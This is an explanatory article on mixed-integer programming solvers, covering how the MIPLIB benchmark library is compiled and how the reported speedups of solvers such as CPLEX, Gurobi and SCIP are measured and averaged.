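# MIPLIB and the measured speedup of mixed-integer programming solvers

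## What a mixed-integer program is and how a solver's speed is measured

A mixed-integer program (MIP) is a problem of maximizing or minimizing a linear function under linear constraints, where some of the variables must be whole numbers. Airlines, railways and power companies solve MIPs in their planning, using programs called solvers that find solutions and prove them optimal. Developers of well-known solvers such as CPLEX, Gurobi, Xpress and SCIP compare them on MIPLIB, a public library of MIPs. Several studies have measured how much faster solvers became on the same hardware. Writers on AI have since cited the results as evidence about algorithmic progress, meaning improvement from better methods and software rather than faster machines.

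Hojny, Besançon and colleagues (2025), in *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*, write a MIP in symbols as

$$\min\ c^{\top}x \quad\text{subject to}\quad Ax \ge b,\qquad \ell_i \le x_i \le u_i \ \text{for all } i,\qquad x_i \in \mathbb{Z}\ \text{for } i \in I.$$

Here $x$ is the list of variables, and $c$ gives the amount that one unit of each variable adds to the total being minimized. Each row of $A$, with its entry in $b$, is one constraint. The variables have lower and upper limits $\ell$ and $u$, and $I$ marks those that must be whole numbers. Flipping the signs in $c$ converts a maximization problem to this form. Without the whole-number condition, the problem is a linear program (LP). An instance is one problem with its numbers filled in, stored as a file.

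Whole-number variables can represent yes-or-no decisions as well as count ships or trucks. For example, a variable that can only be 0 or 1 can represent whether a company opens a plant. A constraint that limits the plant's output to its capacity times that variable then prevents a closed plant from producing anything. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) lists the first successful applications, from the 1960s. Phillips Petroleum used a MIP to relocate factories in Europe, British planners chose ships and transport aircraft for military deployments, and the National Coal Board picked mines to close.

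The whole-number condition makes these problems hard. Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that an LP can be solved in time that grows no faster than a polynomial in its size. MIP is NP-hard, as the survey *Operational Research* (2023) notes, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem.

### Branch and bound on a small example

Suppose a workshop makes two products and earns 5 on each unit of the first and 4 on each unit of the second. The first takes 6 hours of labour and 1 kilogram of material, the second 4 hours and 2 kilograms. There are 24 hours and 6 kilograms to spend. With $x$ and $y$ for the two quantities, the problem is to

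$$\text{maximize } 5x+4y \quad\text{subject to}\quad 6x+4y\le 24,\quad x+2y\le 6,\quad x,y\ge 0 \text{ and whole}.$$

A solver starts by dropping the whole-number requirement, which leaves an LP called the LP relaxation. If an LP has an optimum and its region has corners, at least one corner is optimal. This region has four corners: (0, 0), (4, 0), (3, 1.5) and (0, 3). The best is (3, 1.5), which earns 21. That plan isn't possible in practice because half a unit can't be sold. But the relaxation allows every plan that the original problem allows, so no whole-number plan can earn more than 21.

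Rounding does not give the best whole-number solution here. The point (3, 2) needs 26 hours of labour, more than is available, and (3, 1) is feasible but earns 19, less than the best solution earns. Rounding can even fail to give a feasible solution, as in an example from the Bilkent University lecture slides *Solving Integer Programming Models with Branch-and-Bound* (2021), where rounding the fractional variable either up or down breaks a constraint.

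Branch and bound, which Ailsa Land and Alison Doig published in 1960, splits the problem instead. Since $y$ cannot be 1.5, it is either at most 1 or at least 2, and the solver treats these as two smaller problems, each with its own LP relaxation. No whole-number plan gets lost in the split. The full search takes five LPs:

| Part of the problem | Optimum of its LP relaxation | Value |
|---|---|---|
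| Everything | (3, 1.5) | 21 |
| $y \ge 2$ | (2, 2) | 18 |
| $y \le 1$ | (3.33, 1) | 20.67 |
| $y \le 1$ and $x \le 3$ | (3, 1) | 19 |
| $y \le 1$ and $x \ge 4$ | (4, 0) | 20 |

The part with $y \ge 2$ needs no more work, because its relaxation already has a whole-number optimum, worth 18. The part with $y \le 1$ might contain a plan worth up to 20.67, so the solver splits it on $x$. The relaxations of both halves have whole-number optima. The best plan is (4, 0), worth 20, and no remaining part could contain a better one.

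The order of the search matters too. Every whole-number plan here earns a whole amount, so the bound of 20.67 can be rounded down to 20. A solver that tried $x \ge 4$ first would find the plan worth 20 and could discard the $x \le 3$ half without solving its LP. On large instances, which variable the solver splits and which part it searches next can determine whether the search ends in reasonable time.

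### What a cutting plane saves

Now take one eighth of the labour constraint and one quarter of the material constraint and add them:

$$\tfrac18(6x+4y)+\tfrac14(x+2y)\ \le\ \tfrac{24}{8}+\tfrac64, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad x+y\le 4.5.$$

This inequality follows from the existing constraints, so it rules out nothing new. But the sum of two whole numbers is whole, so any whole-number plan must satisfy $x+y\le 4$. This constraint is a cutting plane, which removes fractional solutions but no whole-number solution. It excludes the point (3, 1.5) and keeps all 13 whole-number plans. The LP relaxation now has its optimum at (4, 0), with a value of 20. Since this is a whole-number plan, the search ends without any branching. Adding half the labour constraint to twice the cutting plane gives $5x+4y\le 20$, which confirms the bound.

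Solving two LPs instead of five saves little. But the parts of a search, called nodes, can multiply with every split. Fifty yes-or-no variables allow $2^{50}$ combinations, about a quadrillion. If a search had to go through all of them, a machine 1,000 times faster could handle only about ten more variables in the same time, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024. A constraint that tightens the bound near the top of the tree can remove most of the tree at once.

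*Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) compares two versions of CPLEX on a supply-chain model. CPLEX 5.0, from 1997, went through 489,870 nodes to solve it. CPLEX 11.0, from 2007, added 215 cutting planes and needed 12 nodes. Other parts of the solver had also improved, so the cuts account for only part of the reduction. A faster processor would not have reduced the number of nodes, only the time spent on each one.

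The reverse experiment is to run an old solver on a new machine. In *Progress in Academic Computational Integer Programming*, Koch, Martin and Pfetsch (2016) recompiled SIP, a solver from the 1990s, and ran it on a computer about 30 times faster than the original. Out of 59 instances, it solved only about five more than before, and mostly it just solved the same ones sooner.

Each cutting plane makes the LPs bigger, which can slow the solver. In *Constraint Integer Programming*, the thesis that introduced SCIP, Achterberg found that the total running time was 70 percent longer when the solver added every cut it could find than when it selected cuts carefully.

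### Presolve, heuristics and proof

Presolve simplifies an instance before the search begins, for example by fixing variables, deleting redundant constraints or tightening the ones that remain. Heuristics are quick methods that look for good whole-number solutions but are not guaranteed to find the best one.

Presolve can determine whether a solver finishes at all. Bixby's slides include a small problem that reduces to maximizing $x+y$ subject to $2x+2y\le 1$, where $x$ and $y$ can be any integers. Presolve divides the constraint by 2 and rounds the right-hand side down to get $x+y\le 0$, so the maximum is 0. Without presolve, branch and bound never finishes, because however many times it splits the problem, some subproblem remains in which one variable can increase and the other decrease while their sum stays at 0.5. Bixby drew the example from a customer's model with only 51 variables,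 on which a solver had processed 32 million nodes over 1.4 days without improving the solution or the bound.

Achterberg switched off SCIP's components one at a time on 244 instances. Without cutting planes the solver took more than twice as long on average, and without presolve about 1.9 times as long. Without heuristics it took only 14 percent longer, but that figure measures the time to prove a solution optimal. It understates the value of heuristics to the many users who do not need that proof.

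During a search, the solver tracks the value of the best solution found so far and a bound that no solution can beat. In the workshop example, these were 18 and 20.67 after the first split. The difference between them is the gap, and a solution is proved optimal when the gap closes. A solver may find the best solution hours before it can prove that nothing better exists. Mittelmann's talk *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (2019, updated March 2026) includes a test on 233 MIPLIB instances known to have solutions. SCIP found a solution for 204 of them and proved optimality for 77. The usual speedup figures measure the time to prove optimality, so a planner who stops at the first decent schedule may have gained more or less than those figures suggest.

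### Averaging speedups

The speedup factor on an instance is the old running time divided by the new one. A study has hundreds of these and wants one number. Suppose there are two instances, with factors of 1 and 100. Their arithmetic mean is 50.5. Their geometric mean, the square root of 1 × 100, is 10. (For $n$ factors it is the $n$th root of their product.)

The geometric mean of the ratios between two solvers' times gives the same comparison whichever solver one divides by. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a Northeastern University course text, illustrates this with two computers. Computer A runs two programs in 1 and 1,000 seconds, and computer B runs them in 10 and 100. The ratios of B's times to A's have an arithmetic mean of 5.05, which makes B look five times slower, but the ratios of A's times to B's have the same mean, which makes A look slower. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases.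 However, it does not measure total time, which is what counts for someone who has to run both programs. B takes 110 seconds in total and A takes 1,001.

Very short times cause another problem. An instance that drops from 0.1 to 0.01 seconds has a factor of 10, just like one that drops from ten hours to one, though nobody would notice the first. The common remedy is the shifted geometric mean of the running times $t_1,\dots,t_n$,

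$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}(t_i+s)\right)^{1/n}-\,s,$$

which adds a constant $s$ to every time and subtracts it again at the end. With $s$ at 10 seconds, the first instance contributes a ratio of 10.1 to 10.01, practically 1, while the second still contributes almost its full 10. Mittelmann uses a shift of 10 seconds, and Hojny and colleagues use 1.

The choice of mean can change which of two solver settings looks better, as Achterberg showed with a made-up example that uses node counts instead of times. Setting B needs 10 percent more nodes than setting A on eight of ten instances and twice as many on the largest, but on one easy instance it needs 1 node where A needs 100. B is 27 percent better by the geometric mean, 6 percent worse by the shifted geometric mean with a shift of 100 nodes, and 89 percent worse by the arithmetic mean.

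Running time also depends on luck. Listing the same constraints in a different order doesn't change the problem mathematically, but it can send the search down a different path and change the running time a great deal. Hojny and colleagues therefore ran each of their 349 MIP instances three times, with different random seeds.

### Instances the old solver never finishes

Some runs would go on for years, so every test limits how long a solver may run on an instance before the instance counts as unsolved. Suppose the limit is one hour, the new solver needs 36 seconds, and the old one is still running after an hour. The usual practice is to record the old solver's time as 3,600 seconds, which gives a speedup factor of 100. The true factor is more than 100, but the test doesn't show how much more. Bixby followed this practice in his test of CPLEX versions, with a limit of 30,000 seconds, and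 it remains common. For example, *H-PDLP* (2026), a paper on solving LPs with graphics processors, also records failed runs at the time limit.

With enough such instances, the average speedup depends heavily on the time limit. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared old and new solvers on MIPLIB instances under several limits. On the same instances, the new solvers were on average 37 times faster with a one-hour limit and 335 times faster with a 24-hour limit.

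Leaving out the instances that only one solver finishes avoids this, but it favours the weaker solver. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch imagine a solver that only checks whether setting every variable to zero is a valid solution, on instances where any valid solution will do. It would fail on almost every instance, but no solver could beat it on the few it solved. Another measure is the number of instances each solver finishes. This number also depends on the limit and on the choice of instances, but Koch, Martin and Pfetsch still consider it more informative than the speedup factor, because the factor is meaningless for an instance that the old solver would practically never finish.

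## How MIPLIB is compiled, and what its records show

Robert Bixby, E.A. Boyd and R.R. Indovina created MIPLIB in 1992 to give researchers real MIPs to test their solvers on. It is now in its sixth edition. Companies now solve larger and more varied problems than they did in 1992, and solvers and computers have improved so much that many older instances no longer distinguish a good solver from a better one.

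MIPLIB 2.0 came next, and in 1996 Bixby, Sebastian Ceria, Cassandra McZeal and Martin Savelsbergh released MIPLIB 3.0. Alexander Martin, Tobias Achterberg and Thorsten Koch made the 2003 edition. The early libraries were small. The candidates for the 2017 edition included 65 instances from MIPLIB 3.0 and only 28 more from the 2003 edition. Sixteen people from universities and companies compiled MIPLIB 2010, which has 361 instances according to its MIPLIB page. Its benchmark set, for comparing solvers, had 87 instances, all of which solvers of the time could solve. A separate challenge set had 164, many of them unsolved.

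The 87 benchmark instances soon took much less time to solve. Gleixner, Hendel, Gamrath and colleagues (2021), in *MIPLIB 2017*, measured the change with a virtual best solver, which takes the fastest of CPLEX, Gurobi and Xpress on each instance. The shifted geometric mean of its running times fell from 36.3 seconds in 2011 to 13.5 seconds in December 2018, on the same hardware. For the virtual worst solver, which takes the slowest of the three on each instance, the mean fell from 113.0 to 31.3 seconds. These are speedups by factors of 2.7 and 3.6, or roughly 16 percent a year from better algorithms.

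### Selecting the 2017 edition

Committee members picked the instances for earlier editions by hand. For MIPLIB 2017, a committee of 21, including developers of nine solvers, used a more formal procedure. A public call in November 2016 brought in 3,670 new instances. Adding the 2,051 submitted for the 2010 edition made a pool of 5,721.

The pool was lopsided. It included 988 instances from the MiniZinc Challenge, a solver competition, and 785 new ones from NEOS, a free online service for solving optimization problems. One group consisted of 360 versions of the same production-planning problem. A random sample would have reproduced these imbalances, so the committee selected instances in stages:

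| Stage | Instances left |
|---|---|
| All submissions | 5,721 |
| Without those that simple presolve solves or turns into LPs | 5,666 |
| After thinning out large groups based on the same model | 2,182 |
| The collection | 1,065 |
| Members of the collection suitable for benchmarking | 499 |
| The benchmark set | 240 |

The organizers computed 105 features of every instance, such as the number of variables, the share that must be whole numbers, the spread of the coefficients and the types of constraint. They also ran eight solvers on each instance for up to four hours, which took almost 40 years of processor time. There were 1,969 instances that no solver finished and 1,155 that all eight did. Choosing the fastest solver for each instance would solve more instances in two seconds than choosing the slowest would in four hours. Each solver was the fastest on at least one instance.

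The thinning was done by solving a MIP. From each group of more than ten instances based on the same model, it selected the ten that made the smallest difference in features between any two as large as possible. From groups of six to ten, it selected five.

Next, the organizers sorted the remaining 2,182 instances into clusters of similar ones. They did this 11 times, once for each type of feature, because with 105 features at once the distances between instances become too alike to identify similar ones reliably. A second MIP then chose the collection. Let $x_i$ be 1 if instance $i$ gets in and 0 if not. For a cluster $C$, the main balancing constraint is

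$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\delta_C\,y\ \le\ \sum_{i\in C}x_i\ \le\ (1+\varepsilon)\,\delta_C\,y .$$

Here $\delta_C$ measures how much the instances in the cluster differ, and $y$ is a rate that the MIP sets for all clusters in the same sorting. The committee set the tolerance $\varepsilon$ to 0.5. For example, if $\delta_C$ is 6 and $y$ is 2, the target is 12 instances, and 6 to 18 are acceptable. Unusually small clusters have no lower limit, and unusually large ones have no upper limit.

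Other constraints required the collection to include at least one instance from every submitter, but no more than five from any one model group. MiniZinc instances could make up at most 5 percent of the collection and NEOS instances at most a third. At most 20 percent of instances could have 2,000 variables or fewer, and at most half 10,000 or fewer. The committee also capped instances with only yes-or-no variables at 20 percent, since many of those are academic puzzles. Within these limits, the MIP maximized the number of instances selected, counting those suitable for benchmarking double.

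The procedure is transparent but involves judgment. The collection would have had 740 instances with a tolerance of 0.3 and 1,140 with a tolerance of 0.9. Gleixner and colleagues call the result only one of many they could have justified.

The benchmark set had stricter entry conditions. At least one solver had to finish the instance within four hours. An instance that nobody can solve is of little use for comparing solvers' speeds, and four instances from MIPLIB 2003 were still unsolved 15 years later. The committee also excluded instances that typically took a solver less than ten seconds, very large files, and instances with extreme coefficients. It rejected instances on which solvers contradicted each other, unless one solver plainly had a bug. On an instance called bc1, seven solvers found an optimal value of 3.338, while the eighth reported 3.418 as optimal.

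A third MIP selected 240 of the 499 suitable instances. It balanced them by running time as well as by features, with three additional sortings for each of the eight solvers, so that no solver would look better or worse on the benchmark set than on the larger group. It allowed at most two instances from a model group, or one if the group came from NEOS. It also limited the total running time, but this limit turned out not to matter, since a typical solver would need about 14 days for the whole set with a two-hour limit per instance.

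This MIP favoured hard instances by giving each one a weight of

$$1+\tfrac{1}{20}\sqrt{t_{\min}},$$

where $t_{\min}$ is the time of the fastest solver in seconds. An instance that took the fastest solver 100 seconds counts 1.5, and one that took it the full four hours counts 7. As a result, the virtual best of the eight solvers needed more than an hour on 19.6 percent of the new benchmark set. On the 2010 set it needed less than an hour on every instance.

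So MIPLIB's benchmark set is not a random sample of the MIPs that people solve. It leaves out instances that were too easy or impossible in 2017, and its mix of applications reflects the committee's idea of balance. Gleixner and colleagues warn against choosing a solver for a particular application by its average performance on the set.

### The 2019 revision

The numerical checks missed two instances that lie on the border between having a solution and having none. Solvers work with rounded numbers and accept tiny violations of the constraints, so two correct solvers can give different answers on such an instance. Two solvers had found the same optimal value for neos-5075914-elvire, although strictly speaking it has no solution. A solver had reported that neos-3754224-navua was infeasible, but half a year after the release someone sent in a solution that was valid within the tolerances.

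Because deleting them would have upset the balance, the organizers solved a variant of the selection MIP to find the smallest change that preserved it. In June 2019 they exchanged five instances in all, leaving the set at 240. But according to MIPLIB's news log, the archive of benchmark files contained the old version until May 2020, so studies from that year may not all have used the same 240 instances.

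### What the status labels record

MIPLIB labels every instance easy, hard or open. It currently defines an easy instance as one that a standard solver can solve in under an hour on an ordinary desktop computer with at most 16 threads. Hard instances have been solved, but took longer or needed special hardware or algorithms. Nobody has reported solving an open instance.

MIPLIB 2010 began with 134 open instances, and 70 of them were still open at the end of 2018. One of those solved in the meantime is ns1663818, for which nobody had a valid solution until March 2012. According to MIPLIB's change log, the solver SCIP proved a solution optimal in 2014 after about ten days. By July 2017, a commercial solver could do this within an hour.

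For MIPLIB 2017, the organizers publish the labels as text files with one name per line. The file sizes give a rough idea of the numbers. The table divides the 1,065 instances in proportion to the sizes on MIPLIB's download page:

| Label | November 2018 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 12.9 KB, about 660 | 14.6 KB, about 740 |
| Hard | 1.6 KB, about 80 | 2.0 KB, about 100 |
| Open | 6.4 KB, about 330 | 4.3 KB, about 220 |

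The actual numbers of open instances are probably closer to 300 and 200, because open instances tend to have longer names than average. Either way, the open list shrank by about a third in seven years. Most of the reduction came early, with 1.5 of the 2.1 kilobytes gone by May 2020, which Gleixner and colleagues count as 68 solved instances. This pattern looks more like the result of people trying new problems for the first time than of steady improvement in solvers, though progress may also have slowed because the remaining instances are presumably the hardest.

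Another reason the labels are a poor measure of algorithmic progress is that they also depend on hardware. A faster desktop computer can make a hard instance easy without any change in the software. Large machines can also solve open instances through sheer computing power. One NEOS instance was solved after 21 days of restarted runs with ParaXpress, a version of Xpress for parallel computers. Another instance, fhnw-sq3, was resolved when someone proved by hand that it has no solution.

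Some status changes are bookkeeping. In spring 2024 the maintainers moved 30 instances from hard to easy in a single update, but probably not all of them had just become easy. The change log on MIPLIB's site also shows four instances returning to open, and one, called ds, moving from open to hard because people remembered that someone had solved it years earlier as part of MIPLIB 2003.

The best known solution to an instance can also improve for years without changing the instance's label, so a count of solved instances misses this progress. For example, dano3mip, which the 2017 edition kept from earlier ones, had a best known value of 676.56 in December 2019. (All instances in the library are minimization problems, so lower is better.) Later submissions lowered it to 667.56, 665.57 and, in July 2022, 664.02. That is an improvement of less than 2 percent, and the log through 2024 records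 no proof of optimality. On t1717, another old instance, the best value fell by 9 percent, from 174,253 to 158,260, also without a proof.

### Public comparisons and the missing vendors

Hans Mittelmann of Arizona State University has run public comparisons of solvers for many years, and they became the usual place to look up which solver was fastest. They used to include CPLEX, Gurobi and Xpress. Mittelmann writes in *Benchmarks for Optimization Software* that the comparisons stopped including all three "through an action by Gurobi" at the 2018 annual meeting of INFORMS, the main professional society for operations research. IBM and FICO, the owners of CPLEX and Xpress, demanded that he remove their results. Gurobi withdrew in August 2024, and the developers of another solver, MindOpt, did the same on 24 December.

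The comparisons continue without them. *Visualizations of Mittelmann benchmarks*, a website that charts the results, has these for the 240 benchmark instances on 30 November 2025, with eight threads. The score is average running time relative to COPT, a commercial solver:

| Solver | Score | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| COPT | 1.00 | 91% |
| XSMOO | 4.14 | 72% |
| XOPT | 5.09 | 67% |
| HiGHS | 6.61 | 65% |
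| SCIPC | 7.34 | 60% |
| SCIP | 8.41 | 55% |

Picking the fastest of the six on every instance would give a score of 0.85, so the other five add little to COPT. The table can't show whether COPT is also faster than Gurobi, CPLEX or Xpress. The withdrawals interrupted the most convenient public record of how the leading commercial solvers improve from year to year.

A newer benchmark, MIPfeas, partly gets around this. GAMS, a company that sells optimization software, started it in 2026 and describes it in *Expanding the Focus Introducing the MIPfeas Benchmark* (2026). Many commercial solvers' licences forbid users to publish comparisons, so GAMS ran COPT, CPLEX and Xpress but published only the best, mean and worst of the three results on each instance, without saying which solver produced which result.

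MIPfeas measures how soon a solver finds good solutions. At each moment of a ten-minute run, the solver has a penalty. It is 2 while there is no solution. Once there is one, with value $x$ against a known optimum $x^*$ of the same sign, the penalty is

$$\frac{x-x^*}{\max(|x|,|x^*|)},$$

which falls to 0 when the solver reaches the optimum. (If the signs differ, it is 1.) The score, called the primal integral, is the average penalty over the run. Suppose the optimum is 100 and a solver finds a solution worth 125 after one minute and the optimum after five. Its penalty is 2 for one minute, 0.2 for four and 0 for the last five, so the score is 0.28. It would get the same score if it never proved that 100 is optimal.

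The test covers the 233 instances of the MIPLIB benchmark set that have solutions. In October 2026 GAMS ran all the solvers on the same machine, a small NVIDIA computer with both an ordinary processor and a graphics processor (GPU):

| Solver | Mean score (lower is better) | Found a solution | Proved an optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of three commercial | 0.0044 | 232 | 212 |
| cuOpt (GPU) | 0.0088 | 232 | 86 |
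| ReXi | 0.0103 | 223 | 113 |
| Mean of three commercial | 0.0122 | 226 | 180 |
| SCIP-Conc | 0.0168 | 223 | 115 |
| Worst of three commercial | 0.0202 | 221 | 144 |
| HiGHS | 0.0447 | 217 | 128 |
| SCIP | 0.0609 | 207 | 82 |
| Cbc | 0.0980 | 191 | 77 |

NVIDIA's cuOpt, an open-source solver that uses the GPU, found good solutions sooner than any other solver that GAMS names. It would look weak on the usual test because it proved optimality on only 86 instances, fewer than HiGHS. ReXi and SCIP-Conc, which run several differently configured copies of SCIP in parallel and let them share solutions, also did far better than SCIP alone.

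The GPU solver is also improving quickly. In GAMS's tests on the same GPU, cuOpt's April 2026 release had less than half the mean score of the previous release. A much more powerful GPU lowered the October score only from 0.0088 to 0.0076. However, GAMS ran each solver only once per instance, and NVIDIA provided some of the hardware and advised on the benchmark. The mean for the three commercial solvers includes the slowest, so one of them may beat cuOpt.

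The October figures allow a rough comparison with 2017, when the best of eight solvers needed more than an hour on a fifth of the benchmark set. In 2026, the best of three proved optimality within ten minutes on 212 of 233 instances (91 percent). But the 2026 runs used a newer machine and ten threads, while most of the 2017 runs used four, so better algorithms account for only part of the gain.

### Machine learning, and the next edition

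New methods also come from outside GPU computing. The solver Local-MIP improves solutions by local search instead of branch and bound, and its developers reported in 2025 that it had found new best solutions for ten open instances.

Other researchers use machine learning to make decisions inside a solver, and MIPLIB is an awkward test for their methods. A learned rule works best on instances like those it was trained on, and the committee worked hard to keep similar instances out of the library. *Beyond Local Selection* (2025), which trains a model to choose cutting planes, describes learning across the entire library as extremely challenging. It instead uses 40 similar instances, 32 for training and eight for testing. Eight instances are very few for an average speedup, because running times vary so much by chance. A company that solves nearly the same problem every night could still gain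 more from such a method than any MIPLIB result would suggest.

Work on automatic tuning covers more of the library. *Log-Driven Semantic Tuning for Mixed Integer Programming Solvers* (2026) adjusts a solver's settings based on its log and tests this method on 59 randomly drawn benchmark instances. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) presents an agent for the same task and uses all 240 benchmark instances. In its runs, COPT with default settings solved 191 of the 240 within ten minutes, which leaves little room for improvement.

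By the standard used to retire the 2010 benchmark set, the 2017 set is due for replacement. The organizers called for submissions to a "MIPLIB 2024", due by 30 November 2024, but two years later there is no sign of a seventh edition. MIPLIB's download page, which has files dated as late as January 2026, offers only the 2017 edition, and both tuning studies, from November 2026, still use it.

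## How much faster solvers became: Bixby's CPLEX test and the 2001 to 2020 study

The best-known speedup figure for MIP solvers comes from a test that Robert Bixby ran in late 2007. Over almost twenty years, Bixby had collected real-world models from companies and universities. He selected 1,892 of them as representative and used these instead of MIPLIB. He ran twelve versions of CPLEX on each model, from 1.2, the first that could solve MIPs, to 11, which was then new. He recompiled the old versions for identical machines so that faster hardware could not affect the result. Each run had a limit of 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours.

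Bixby then compared each version with the one before it, using only the models that at least one of the two had solved. He counted a failed run as 30,000 seconds and took the geometric mean of the ratios of running times as the speedup between the two versions. Version 2.1 was about 3.1 times faster than 1.2, and version 3.0 was nearly 5.5 times faster than 2.1 because its dual simplex algorithm, a method of solving LPs, had matured. Multiplying all eleven speedups gave a total of over 29,000.

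Bixby's choice of models favoured a high measured speedup. In his 2015 slides, he starts with a library of 2,791 models and removes 559 easy ones, 348 duplicates and some others, leaving 1,852 for the test. Leaving out easy models is normal, since nobody needs them solved faster. But Koch and colleagues point out in their study of solvers from 2001 to 2020 that the measured speedup grows as more models are discarded as too easy.

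### The jump in 1998

The largest speedup by far, a factor of more than 10, came with version 6.5 in 1998. According to Bixby, commercial solvers had used much the same MIP methods since the 1970s and had become faster only because computers and LP algorithms did. Researchers had published about thirty years of work on cutting planes and presolve. In the 1980s, two groups modified commercial solvers to show that these ideas could solve real problems that seemed hopeless for plain branch and bound, but the vendors did not adopt them. For version 6.5, the CPLEX developers went through this research systematically and implemented as much of it as they could.

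So the factor of 10 shows when the ideas reached a commercial product, often decades after someone had thought of them. Such a jump is hard to repeat because the backlog of unused ideas is gone. The eight steps not yet mentioned average a factor of about 1.9 each.

Bixby extends the record with Gurobi, whose first version roughly matched CPLEX 11 in Mittelmann's public tests of 2009. By version 5.0, in 2012, Gurobi had become another 16.2 times faster, bringing the total speedup to about 470,000 times. The 2015 slides give only 12.8 times for the same releases, but they continue to version 6.5 and report a total speedup of over 1.1 million times since 1991. Bixby co-founded the companies behind both solvers, so these are a developer's figures for his own products.

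Other sources report speedups of similar size. *MIPLIB 2010* (Koch, Achterberg and colleagues, 2010) gives a factor of 55,000 for CPLEX from version 1.2 to 12.2 on an internal set of 1,852 models, and about 100 million when faster computers are included. Mittelmann puts the historic speedup at a trillion.

### Why a direct comparison gives 68

Andrea Lodi compared CPLEX 1.2 directly with CPLEX 11.0. Koch and colleagues report a geometric mean speedup of 67.9 on 1,734 models. On 1,852 models, the share solved within 30,000 seconds rose from 15.0 to 67.1 percent.

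The first and last versions are the same as in Bixby's test, and so is the time limit, yet one figure is more than 400 times the other. An example with three versions and two models shows how this can happen:

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy model | 10 s | 1 s | 1 s |
| Hard model | over 30,000 s | over 30,000 s | 300 s |

Bixby's method compares versions A and B on the easy model only, because neither version solves the hard one. This gives a speedup of 10. From B to C, the speedup is 1 on the easy model and 100 on the hard one, so the geometric mean is again 10. Multiplying the two steps gives a total speedup of 100. Comparing A with C directly gives speedups of 10 and 100, with a geometric mean of about 32.

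The true speedup differs from both numbers and depends on how long A would have taken to solve the hard model. If A would have finished after 31,000 seconds, just past the limit, the true average is about 32 and the chain overstates it threefold. If A would have needed three million seconds, about five weeks, the true average is 316 and both methods understate it.

Because of the time limit, the direct figure can only err on the low side. The chained figure can be too high or too low, because it is accurate only if the progress between two early versions, measured on the few models they could solve, would have been the same on the hard models that only later versions solved. Multiplying the steps together also compounds any error. A factor of only about 1.7 per step, over eleven steps, produces the whole gap between 67.9 and 29,000.

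Lodi's figure is probably much too low. Version 11.0 solved only about 1,240 of the 1,852 models. If the 1,734 come from the same library, neither version solved several hundred of them, and each of those would count as a speedup factor of 1. Leaving them out would raise the average to roughly 360. But a direct test with this time limit could hardly reach 29,000, because the solving time for nearly every model would have to fall from 30,000 seconds to about one.

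*Comparisons of Commercial MIP Solvers and an Adaptive Memory (Tabu Search) Procedure* (Hvattum, Løkketangen and Glover, 2012) quotes another of Lodi's results, a speedup by a factor of 7.47 from CPLEX 6.5 to 11. If both results come from the same models, the changes from version 1.2 to 6.5 made CPLEX faster by a factor of about 9, which is less than Bixby's factor for the 1998 release alone.

The difference affects the comparison between software and hardware progress. Bixby ends his slides by comparing a 2015 solver on a 1991 computer with a 1991 solver on a 2015 computer, and says the first would be about 400 times faster. Given a software speedup of 1.1 million, this implies that computers became about 2,800 times faster. Replacing the CPLEX chain with Lodi's 67.9 lowers the software speedup to about 2,600, which makes the two options nearly equal. Since 67.9 is too low, the new solver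 on the old computer is probably still faster, but nobody knows by how much.

Other direct comparisons cover shorter periods. Koch and colleagues summarize a 2004 study by Bixby and others, in which CPLEX 8.0 (2002) was about 12 times faster than CPLEX 5.0 (1997) on 758 models. On models that took version 5.0 more than 27 hours, it was 528 times faster. Achterberg and Wunderling compared version 8.0 with CPLEX 12.5 (2012) on 2,928 models and found that the newer version was 4.71 times faster on average, and up to 78.6 times faster on models that were challenging for version 8.0. With a limit of 10,000 seconds, version 8.0 failed to solve 732 models and version 12.5 failed to solve 87.

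The high speedup factors for hard models are real but somewhat inflated, because the researchers selected models by how long the old version took. This selection includes models on which the old version was slow only by chance.

An average speedup over a broad library is also a poor guide to the speedup on one kind of problem. Hvattum and colleagues tested 205 instances of a single class in which every variable is a yes-or-no decision. After correcting for hardware, they estimated that CPLEX 12.1 solved the medium-hard instances only about 3.5 times faster than version 6.5. Xpress showed no gain in speed between versions 12 and 20, although it found better solutions on the instances it could not finish.

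### Solvers of 2001 and 2020 on MIPLIB

The 2022 study by Thorsten Koch, Timo Berthold, Jaap Pedersen and Charlie Vanaret avoids several of these problems because it compares old and new solvers directly instead of chaining comparisons, uses public instances, and doesn't depend on one company's product. For MIPs, it compares the virtual best of CPLEX 7.0 and Xpress 14.10, from 2000 and 2002, with the virtual best of CPLEX 12.10, Gurobi 9.0 and Xpress 8.11, from 2019 and 2020. All the solvers ran on the same modern desktop computer with a limit of 24 hours.

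The test set had 339 instances from the 2003, 2010 and 2017 editions of MIPLIB. Koch and colleagues left out instances that the new solvers could not solve within six hours, and those that both old and new solvers solved too quickly to time properly. Both the old and new solvers could solve 105 of the 339 instances, and on these the new solvers were about 50 times faster by the shifted geometric mean. The slowest instance that the old solvers finished within a day took the new ones less than three minutes.

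Some of the factor of 50 comes from hardware, although Koch and colleagues call it purely algorithmic. The new solvers could use up to eight processor cores, while the old ones used only one for MIPs. The extra cores helped only because developers had redesigned the solvers to use them.

To measure hardware separately, Koch and colleagues found a working Pentium III computer and ran unchanged CPLEX code on both it and the new machine. The code solves network problems, a special type of LP, and takes exactly the same number of steps in both versions of CPLEX. The new computer was about 20 times faster. Multiplying this by the software speedup of 50 gives their headline figure of 1,000 for software and hardware together. Their slides also show that when other work keeps all the new computer's cores busy, its average time rises from 56 to 121 seconds, which reduces the hardware speedup to about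 9.

Individual instances vary widely around that. These five compare the old solvers on the Pentium III with the new ones on the modern computer:

| Instance | Nodes, old | Nodes, new | Time, old | Time, new | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nw04 | 131 | 24 | 54 s | 1.62 s | 33 |
| air05 | 1,961 | 2,189 | 440 s | 2.11 s | 209 |
| qiu | 36,452 | 4,434 | 1,393 s | 1.49 s | 935 |
| bell5 | 687,056 | 915 | 411 s | 0.03 s | 13,700 |
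| neos1171737 | 28,354 | 1 | 116,745 s | 2.67 s | 43,725 |

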